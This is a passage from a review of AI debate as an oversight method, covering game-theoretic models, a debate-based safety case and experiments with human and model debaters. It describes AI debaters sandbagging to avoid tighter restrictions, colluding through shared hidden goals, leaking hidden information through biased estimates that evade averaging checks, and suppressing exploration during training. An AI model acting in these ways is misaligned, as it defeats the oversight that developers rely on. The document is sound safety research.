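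In one of their examples, a developer tests an agent and then sets a limit on its actions, such as a spending limit. The agent's bias is how far above the right action it aims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best limit for an agent with capability c and bias b is the smaller of c and 1 − b. A weak agent with capability 0.7 and bias 0.1 should get a limit of 0.7. A strong agent with capability 1 and bias 0.4 should get a limit of 0.6, so it can get a higher limit by posing as the weak one.

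If the biases are reversed, the weak agent's limit should be 0.6 and the strong agent's 0.9, and neither can gain by pretending. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing works as well as full knowledge when more capable agents are less biased, but no better than setting one limit for everyone when they are more biased.

In debate, this means that finding a flaw proves a debater was able to, but a debater that finds nothing might not have tried. Within a single debate, a zero-sum reward discourages holding back, because holding back makes losing more likely. But a debater might still hold back if a strong performance would lead to tighter restrictions or retraining. Developers should therefore avoid rules that give an AI system more freedom for performing worse.

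The win rate may not reveal that models are holding back. If two copies of a model hold back equally, each still wins half of its debates, just as if both had tried their hardest. The developer would need an outside measure, such as how often the copies find known flaws.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how competition can correct biases that the designer cannot observe. Two agents each choose an action, and the designer wants both actions to match the true state. The designer knows that the agents' biases pull in opposite directions and how their sizes are related. For example, if the biases are equal in size and the agents answer 60 and 40, the gap of 20 shows that each is off by 10, so the right answer is 50. By making each agent's reward depend on both actions, the designer can get both agents to act almost exactly as intended.

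Debate's zero-sum reward is already a simple kind of coupling, but the stronger result depends on opposing biases. Two copies of a model that both lean towards 60 would leave no gap for the designer to learn from. Assigning them opposite sides makes them argue differently, but they may still share a blind spot.

### What the transcript conveys

Even if both debaters do their best and the verdict is correct, they still have some freedom in how they argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. It can win by choosing true evidence that also points to neglect. The opponent has little reason to object, because every statement is accurate and the debate is not about fault.

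The paper measures this effect in the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice estimates the probability of each step in an argument and Bob can challenge her estimates. Alice shifts every estimate slightly up if a hidden statement is true and slightly down if it is false. Bob has to tolerate small differences because both estimate from samples. In the most favourable case for the protocol, a shift of just under 0.04 percentage points keeps Alice's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of her chance with exact estimates.

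The leaked information grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the transcript has revealed the hidden statement. With the shift just described, revealing the statement would take on the order of six million steps, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves open, so a debate of a thousand steps leaks very little. Selecting evidence, as in the bridge example, could convey far more in a single step, but the theorem does not cover it.

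The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent estimates as well as any single one. Averaging over many steps tends to cancel random errors but leaves a constant shift in place, and a window of 256 steps makes a shift of this size detectable. An unbiased Alice then wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while a biased one wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires more checking by the judge. It also catches only shifts in a constant direction, so Alice could alternate between upward and downward shifts in a pattern the reader knew, and they would average out to zero.

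### Learning from verdicts

Most game models describe debaters who already play well. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who learn only from the judge's verdicts, and show how a lazy opponent can prevent this learning.

In their example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. One debater, the Proposer, answers it and supports the answer with one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth if the Proposer uses the good argument, but believes the opponent if it uses the bad one. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after a loss.

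If the opponent always agrees, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument wins every round and never changes. The chance of such a start is one in four, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long training lasts. If the opponent always disagrees, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The agreeable opponent counts as optimal in this example because opponents are judged by their worst case, in which every opponent loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging the opponent only on losses it could have avoided, a measure called regret. Ordinary training rewards actual wins, so it would probably teach the opponent to disagree anyway, though it might not if the opponent seldom tried disagreeing. Regret would also be hard for a developer to calculate without already knowing which arguments no one could refute.

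Even when opposing debaters minimise their worst-case regret, they can be wrong in half of the rounds on a problem that cooperating debaters learn after at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters in this model both aim to find the right answer. A developer cannot assume that of two AI systems, which would be colluding if they cooperated for some other purpose.

### Collusion

Kovařík and Carey describe the typical bargain between debaters as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It can arise if both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, or if both lose reward when a debate is inconclusive. In proposer-critic debate, where both models can win, a critic could also gain by approving a false answer that the judge would accept.

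The usual reply is that a zero-sum reward leaves nothing to bargain over, because a debater that breaks such an agreement wins the debate.

This reply holds only if the debaters care only about the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* models a debater's objective as its result in the debate plus a weighted hidden goal. If two debaters share the hidden goal, their debate results still cancel out, but both can gain by advancing that goal. They could each win half the time and use every transcript to pursue it.

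Deducting reward for computation has a similar effect, because both debaters get more reward if they agree to search less, and each still wins half of the time. The reward for the verdict is still zero-sum, but the total reward is not. A fixed computation budget would avoid this if debaters gained nothing by leaving some of it unused.

Schemes that give up the zero-sum reward need particular care. Bergemann and colleagues describe peer scoring, which rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts the other agent's report. In their example, each of two agents privately sees H or L. Half of the time the true state is 1 and both see H. Otherwise the state is 0, and one agent sees H and the other L. The scores work out as follows:

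| Reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Both report H | 7/9 each |
| One reports H and the other L | 1/9 for H and 1 for L |
| Both report L | −1 each |

An agent that expects the other to be honest does best by being honest too, and honest agents earn an average of 2/3 each. But if both always report H, each earns 7/9, and the designer learns nothing about the state. In a single round, either agent could earn more by switching to L, so this agreement is unstable between independent agents. Two copies of one model that always made the same choice might keep to it. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, and they expect later work to look for mechanisms that deter collusion.

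Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether the debaters argued fairly, but warn that this question could be harder to judge than the original one. If the same two models took part, they could collude there as well.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims:

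1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which the agent works can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires training to come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy, including one it has never tried. But training can settle far from such an equilibrium. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the Proposer keeps its wrong answer forever because the opponent never tries the reply that would defeat it. An agent might also deliberately avoid trying certain strategies. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Jang and others (2026) in which models suppress their own exploration so that a capability never appears during training.

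Buhl and colleagues respond by making their argument conditional on guarantees about exploration, and they consider how to obtain these guarantees an open research problem. To keep the agent honest in deployment, they propose to continue training it on the work it does there. They do not claim that it will never be dishonest, so they need the fourth claim.

That claim limits where anyone could use the agent. If one answer in a thousand is dishonest, an agent that answers 10,000 questions will give about ten dishonest answers, and it may give them where they do the most harm. A research programme that repeats its important experiments could probably tolerate ten false results, but the same error rate would be unacceptable where one false answer could cause a catastrophe.

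## Experiments with human debaters

The economic and game models have to assume how well debaters argue and how judges respond. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University (NYU) ran three experiments with people as both debaters and judges. In the first two, arguments for opposing answers did not help the judges. In the third, Michael and colleagues hid the evidence from the judge and let the debate run as long as the judge wanted, and debate helped.

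### The hidden-story experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, so judges could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge. They kept only questions that most people given 45 seconds with the story had answered wrongly and everyone given unlimited time had answered correctly. Each session used the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

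This was a hidden-text setting, in which the debaters could read the story and the judge saw only what they quoted. A debate had four steps:

1. The judge says how likely each answer is.
2. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters reply one after the other. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate.

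A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Software checked and highlighted the quotations, so nobody could invent one. A consultant had twice the space, so the judge could receive as much text per round as from two debaters.

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. Between February and August 2023, they completed 413 sessions in four conditions. In two of the conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always a person.

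| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotations per round, in characters (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Information gained per round, in bits | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

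With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points, a difference that is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04). A rough 95% interval for the difference is about zero to 21 points.

Judges could not have reached 100% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Michael and colleagues estimate the ceiling at 92.5%. Accuracy also varied a lot between judges. The better half were right in at least 90% of their human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates.

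### How the scoring worked

The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first part is a proper scoring rule, so judges did best by reporting what they really believed. A judge who gave the correct answer 99% lost almost nothing, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 1% scored about −6.6.

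The 0.05 penalty was meant to stop the debaters from quoting the whole story to the judge. A judge who had seen the whole story would no longer have depended on the debaters, and the experiment would not have tested whether debate can make up for a gap in knowledge.

Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally assigned to their answer, with no penalty for length. A penalty would have encouraged debaters who expected to lose to do so faster, perhaps by arguing badly. Debaters still had reason to be brief, because each extra round lowered the judge's score.

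Like the payments in Beniers and colleagues' model, this reward keeps the losing side working. A debater earned one point for raising the judge's probability from 1% to 2%, the same as for raising it from 50% to 100%.

However, the reward is not exactly zero-sum. If the judge stays at 50%, the two debaters' scores add up to −2, but if the judge ends at 90% for one of them, they add up to about −3.5. Two debaters who each expected to win half of the time would therefore both score higher on average if the judge stayed at 50%. This incentive probably mattered little to students competing for places on a leaderboard, but AI systems trained on this reward could learn to keep debates inconclusive.

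### When another round pays

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so a judge who is 50% confident in an answer has one bit of uncertainty. A judge who is 90% confident has about 0.47 bits. Under the scoring rule, another round is worth having if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits.

Suppose a judge is 90% confident and thinks the next round will either raise this to 95% or lower it to 50%. To be consistent, the judge must give the rise a probability of eight in nine. The round would then reduce the judge's uncertainty from about 0.47 bits to an average of about 0.37, and this reduction of 0.10 bits is twice the 0.05-bit penalty for a round. Above about 99.4% confidence, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remains, so no further round can reduce it by more than the penalty.

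In human debates, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round, nearly twice the scoring penalty for each round. In the other three conditions, they gained 0.01 bits or less per round. The average judge in those conditions would have scored better by giving a probability of 50% and stopping immediately.

Judges in human consultancies were right 74% of the time but learned almost nothing by this measure, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. A judge with that accuracy who always reported 74% confidence would have gained about 0.17 bits per session, whereas an equally accurate judge who always reported 90% would have gained only 0.02. Michael and colleagues found that judges were overconfident in human consultancies. In human debates, judges tended to be underconfident when they were less than 90% sure and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they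 were right 88% of the time.

Even if judges had been calibrated, always stating their true average accuracy, human consultancy would have gained only about 0.04 bits per round, which is less than the penalty for a round. Human debate would have gained about 0.14 bits per round.

### How the work shifted

Human debates took 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story. Human consultancies took 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%.

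Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, based on the number of rounds. The judge's reading fell by less than this suggests, because two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round, while a consultant wrote about 1,000. Over the average number of rounds, that comes to roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The larger reduction was in quotations, which made up about 27% of what the debaters wrote and 40% of what the consultants wrote.

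Michael and colleagues' explanation is that a claim needs less evidence when an opponent has had the chance to refute it. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has little reason to believe anything without a quotation. In a debate, the judge can give some weight to the other side's failure to object, since that side has read the same story. The opponent thus checks claims that the judge would otherwise check by asking for more of the text.

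They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiment did not test it separately. Some of the difference may also come from coaching. In feedback sessions during the study, participants concluded that a consultancy judge should push for a lot of evidence, since nobody else would supply evidence for the other side.

Michael and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a question about a story called "The Cool War". A Russian spy sells arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide whether the spy wants a scapegoat or wants to make trouble for the Americans. The correct answer is that he wants a scapegoat. The dishonest debater quoted the spy telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the spy leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the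 correct answer.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same remark about disturbances. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence a supporter of the other answer would use. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but not that the spy had planted the invoice. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help either. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

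### What went wrong, task by task

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged each with one or more causes. The table groups the main causes by investigative task.

| Task | Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
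| Finding evidence | The honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Checking claims | The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Checking claims | The dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Contesting the other side | The honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Deciding when to stop | The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
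| Deciding when to stop | The judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 8% | 4% |
| None | The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |

The percentages correspond to about 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so each row describes a handful of sessions.

The 52% is about 13 consultancies, or 14% of those with a human consultant. That share alone is larger than the gap in accuracy between debate and consultancy. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, which prevents this kind of failure. Overall, dishonest human consultants misled the judge 40% of the time.

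A persistent judge could sometimes do the investigating that an opposing debater would otherwise do. In one consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the consultant presented a treatment as a way to gain superpowers. The judge kept asking for the text immediately before and after each quotation, giving exact positions. Over nine rounds, these requests turned up a sentence showing that hardly anyone wanted the treatment, and the judge switched to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical and expect the judge's task to get harder with larger bodies of evidence and with experts who are better at hiding things.

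In debate, one debater makes the honest side's whole case. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 11, that debater had better evidence and didn't use it. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should make this mistake less often, though they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. Bowman, who helped run the experiment, is more cautious in his slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He notes that the experiment took many months of intensive work and that there may be few easy gains in accuracy left on these stories.

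Inattentive judges missed arguments, which contributed to errors in about 6% of all debates and 5% of all consultancies. These cases make up a larger share of the errors in debates (38%) than in consultancies (20%), mainly because debates had fewer errors overall. Adding an opponent seems to have helped the judge to obtain evidence but not to read it any better.

### Stopping too early

In about six of the wrong debates, the judge stopped after a single round, when the debaters had written only their opening statements and neither had been able to answer the other. In one debate, the judge stopped at 70% for the wrong answer, assuming there would probably be no follow-up. A judge at 70% still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and a second round would have needed to remove only about 6% of that to be worthwhile.

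Michael and colleagues had chosen the penalty to avoid this. By their calculation, a judge at 90% should continue even if one more round would raise that to only 92%. They suspect that judges stopped early because another round also took time and effort, which the scoring rule did not count. The judges' hourly pay did not depend on their scores, so a better score only earned them a higher place on the leaderboard.

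One proposed remedy is to require at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. Another is to let the judge earn more for being right. Up to a third of the debates that were judged wrongly involved one of these two kinds of early stopping, although some of them would probably have been judged wrongly anyway.

Letting the debaters decide when to stop had worked worse. In pilot sessions, each debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. These debates often ended too early, because honest debaters knew the story and overestimated how convincing they had been to someone who did not. At other times, a debater who was unsure whether a point was settled would argue it repeatedly.

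### GPT-4 as a debater

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of its quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated GPT-4 much lower at answering its opponent.

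GPT-4 was even worse at deceiving judges. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer and 74% of those in which it defended the right one. Its arguments for wrong answers often gave away the deception, sometimes by making a good case for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues conclude that more skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, because replacing GPT-4 with students raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. This would be an important advantage for debate if it held for stronger AI systems. But neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill. Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at lying.

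### Two earlier experiments that found no benefit

Before this study, two experiments tested shorter exchanges on the same kind of question. In both, the judges could look at the story themselves.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the correct or an incorrect answer. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers did not see the opposing argument. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

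Judges did best with the quotations and no arguments. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. So the judges benefited from having someone find the relevant passages, but adding arguments about those passages did not help.

One possible reason is distrust. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The payments also encouraged misleading arguments. Writers earned $0.50 whenever a judge chose their incorrect answer and $0.10 whenever a judge chose their correct one. The higher payment was meant to compensate for the difficulty of defending a wrong answer, but the writers had no opponent who could expose misleading arguments.

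The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a reply to each argument. It also selected judges more carefully, keeping the better half of a group of 32. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain if unsure.

After the replies, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw the quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the payments gave a stronger incentive to abstain, the error rates were almost the same, 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant.

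Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut, so poor writing does not explain the result. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation. A debater defending the better answer to such a question may have no decisive passage to quote.

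Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their own result was different:

- Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another reply. In the earlier experiments, a writer could make a false claim knowing that there would be one rebuttal at most.
- Their judges could ask questions and tell the debaters which points were still unclear.
- Their judges could not see the story. A judge who can skim it may learn more from doing so than from the arguments, and therefore pay them less attention.

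All three changed at once, so the experiments cannot show which one mattered. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later tested trained AI debaters and found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. This suggests that a second turn alone would not have changed the earlier results, though it provides little evidence about longer debates or questions from the judge.

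The experiments also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw only the same quotations. Michael and colleagues compared two opposing experts with one, and did not test quotations alone. Both results could therefore be right. Arguments may add little when a judge can look for the answer, while a second debater may still help when the judge depends entirely on what others choose to reveal.

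### How far the 2023 result can be trusted

The four conditions did not all start at the same time. Michael and colleagues collected human debates from February 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. The group of participants also changed during this time. When regular feedback sessions began, the judges had a lot of practice with debates but were still learning how to handle consultants, which may have favoured debate. After adjustment for differences between judges, the gap between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). The experimental sessions were also not fully independent, because several could share a story or even a question.

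The result also depends on the baseline, because the judge knew that the consultant was wrong half of the time. If a consultant could choose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would also be right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for judges in human debates. The comparison is most relevant where developers have no good reason to believe that an AI system is usually right.

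Another possibility is that the dishonest debaters were not good enough. The students might have missed a strategy that would regularly mislead judges, or given up too easily on answers they knew to be wrong. Michael and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out by reading transcripts, because they would have to invent the missing strategy and guess whether it would have worked.

The judges had no stake in the answers and almost no opinion about them. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%. Two later studies, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used AI debaters and people who held prior beliefs. Both found that debate made these people more accurate.

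Finally, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the core difficulty for such experiments is reproducing the gap between people and much more capable AI systems. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the experimenters also cautions that the experiment covered only one domain. Obfuscated arguments had blocked progress in OpenAI's physics debates. They were not a significant problem in the debates about these stories, but Michael and colleagues leave open whether they would be with harder questions.

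## Experiments with model debaters

Debaters can help a judge by providing evidence the judge lacks, or by helping the judge check an argument when the judge can already see everything needed to check it. The experiments with human debaters could not separate these two kinds of help because people are slow and expensive. Language models can hold thousands of debates, so researchers could compare the hidden-text setting with visible tasks, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. Debate clearly helped when the text was hidden, but it helped only a little or not at all on visible tasks.

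### Debaters optimised to persuade

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took science fiction questions from the same collection as Michael and colleagues but used AI models as debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for three rounds. Each argument could have up to 150 words, and software marked every quotation as verified or unverified. A consultant had 300 words per round, so that transcripts could be equally long in debate and consultancy.

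Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling to make the debaters more persuasive. At each turn, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument, and a second model, which has not seen the story, picks the version most likely to convince a judge. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a developer could also use it on questions that nobody can answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
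|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate from earlier data) |

Debate added 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge, while consultancy added 6 for the model and 18 for people. The human results come from 21 judges and only 47 questions, but debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues had found no such advantage with GPT-4 as the debater. More persuasive debaters may partly explain the difference. In a tournament between 20 versions of four models, the versions that won more often also led to more accurate verdicts when they debated copies of themselves. But best-of-16 sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy in debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% across a series of trials with human judges, and the first trial did not use it.

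More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. Optimisation helped consultants more when they defended a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending right answers but bad at defending wrong ones, which left more room for improvement on wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar finding from an experiment in which arguing for the truth gave a lone AI persuader a smaller advantage than it gave a human one. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

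### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also tested which parts of a debate helped a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third, as in the main experiment. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the dishonest side more.

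Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done slightly better without the arguments. The judges in the new experiment seem to have relied mainly on the quotations to decide, and 13 of the 16 who answered a survey during the trials said they did.

The errors fit this explanation too. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, often leaving out one that would have settled the question. Failures to answer the opponent contributed to only 26% of these errors. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

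In the hidden-text setting, debate helped mainly by supplying evidence. Competition still mattered, because each side had a reason to quote what the other would leave out. But Milgrom and Roberts described this effect, in which opposed parties reveal what they know, and it doesn't require the judge to follow a rebuttal.

It also depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to discover this.

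### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates worked partly because judges could ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting judges comment after each round, for example to ask one debater about an unclear point. Human judges who could comment were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished debate. Model judges were less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate.

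This surprised the researchers, because questions should direct a debate towards whatever the judge is unsure about. One possible reason is that both debaters already had an incentive to present their best quotations, so questions seldom brought out anything new. The debates also had only three rounds, which left room for two sets of questions, whereas judges in the NYU experiment could continue for as long as they liked.

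More rounds of debate did not help the model judges either. They did best after one or two, and GPT-3.5 became much less accurate after the second. In consultancy, by contrast, extra rounds of questions made model judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that questioning made the judges less likely to agree with the consultant.

Michael and colleagues gave three explanations for why the NYU debates succeeded where Parrish and colleagues' shorter ones had failed. Khan and colleagues' debates worked with a fixed end and no questions, so the most likely explanation is that the NYU judges could not see the story.

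### When the judge can see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues had also tried debate on visible tasks, without success. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate was less accurate than the best way of simply asking the model on nine of ten question sets. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common misconceptions. GPT-4's debates did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

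Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They used nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each:

- Three hid a text from the judge, as in the earlier experiments.
- Five were visible and covered school mathematics with solutions in code, logic puzzles, general academic knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science.
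- One was visible and combined text with images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But in half of consultancies, the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. The table compares debate with letting the judge answer alone.

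| Judge | Hidden text | Visible text-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for scalable oversight, because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Only GPT-3.5 benefited significantly from debate on the visible tasks, and one such result among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images.

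Even in the hidden-text setting, every judge did better with access to the text than with a debate about it. Debate was therefore only a partial substitute for reading the source.

### Why the advantage shrank

The main reason is probably that the judge can see the maths problem and reason about it without help. A judge who cannot see a story has to guess, so one good quotation can improve the verdict a lot. On a maths problem, the judge gains only if the debaters' arguments are better than its own reasoning. If the judge is the same model as the debaters, their arguments are unlikely to be much better, and it also has to read a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

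The judges' training may have made this worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that it prepared the judges to answer questions directly, because people usually use and test models that way, and that judging debates is less familiar to them. The researchers propose training judges for this task, which might show that the debates contain useful information that current judges do not use.

There is some evidence for this in the transcripts. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In these puzzles, the judge sees a set of rules and has to decide which of two chains of reasoning follows from them. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

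The single-step challenge assumes that a judge can always settle a disputed step once a debater has pointed to it. In these puzzles, the honest debater often pointed to the step, but the judge failed to settle it. Better search by the debaters would not have fixed this. How much judges check for themselves therefore matters most on visible tasks.

The wrong verdicts on the misconception questions had more varied causes. Six of the 12 came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour. One came from a question that required outside information neither debater could prove to the judge, and more debate between the same models would not have supplied it.

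Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. The first result suggests that rebuttals did little to help judges, since debaters cannot answer each other in a single simultaneous round. But these debaters were only prompted, and a model trained to win might make better use of a second or third round.

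### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given on its own. In the debate version, one debater defends the answer it would have given and its opponent has to defend the other. The first debater's answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible text-only questions and 71% of the questions with images.

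In open consultancy, the judge accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones. In open debate, it rejected wrong answers much more often but also accepted fewer right ones. Overall, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts in the hidden-text setting. On visible tasks, the two methods were about equal with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was better with weaker judges.

Two judges can have about the same overall accuracy even if only one of them catches any mistakes. Suppose a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84% of the time but catches no mistakes. Another judge, after hearing an opponent, rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. This judge is also right about 84% of the time but catches eight mistakes.

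If a developer used the verdicts as rewards, the first judge would reward all 16 wrong answers and the second would reward eight. Debate can therefore improve the training signal for wrong answers without improving overall accuracy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from penalising some of the right answers.

### Training debaters by self-play

The experiments described so far improved debaters through prompts and sampling, but the original proposal was to train them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself. They again used the hidden-text setting, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

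The judge needed training first. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained it on earlier judgements by people, which made its probabilities more accurate. They then trained the debaters as follows:

1. At each turn, the debater being trained writes two alternative speeches.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech until it ends.
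3. The judge says how confident it is in that debater's answer at the end of each branch.
4. The average confidence that follows from a speech becomes its reward.
5. Training makes the debater more likely to write speeches like the better one of each pair.

This procedure never uses the correct answer. It is also zero-sum, because the judge's confidence in the two answers always adds to 100%. Arnesen and colleagues tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence instead, as Michael and colleagues had done with people. The resulting debater won only 41% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.

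The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judges were 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between copies of it. Training consultants made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

To find out why debate helped, the researchers compared it with three versions of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over several stages of training.

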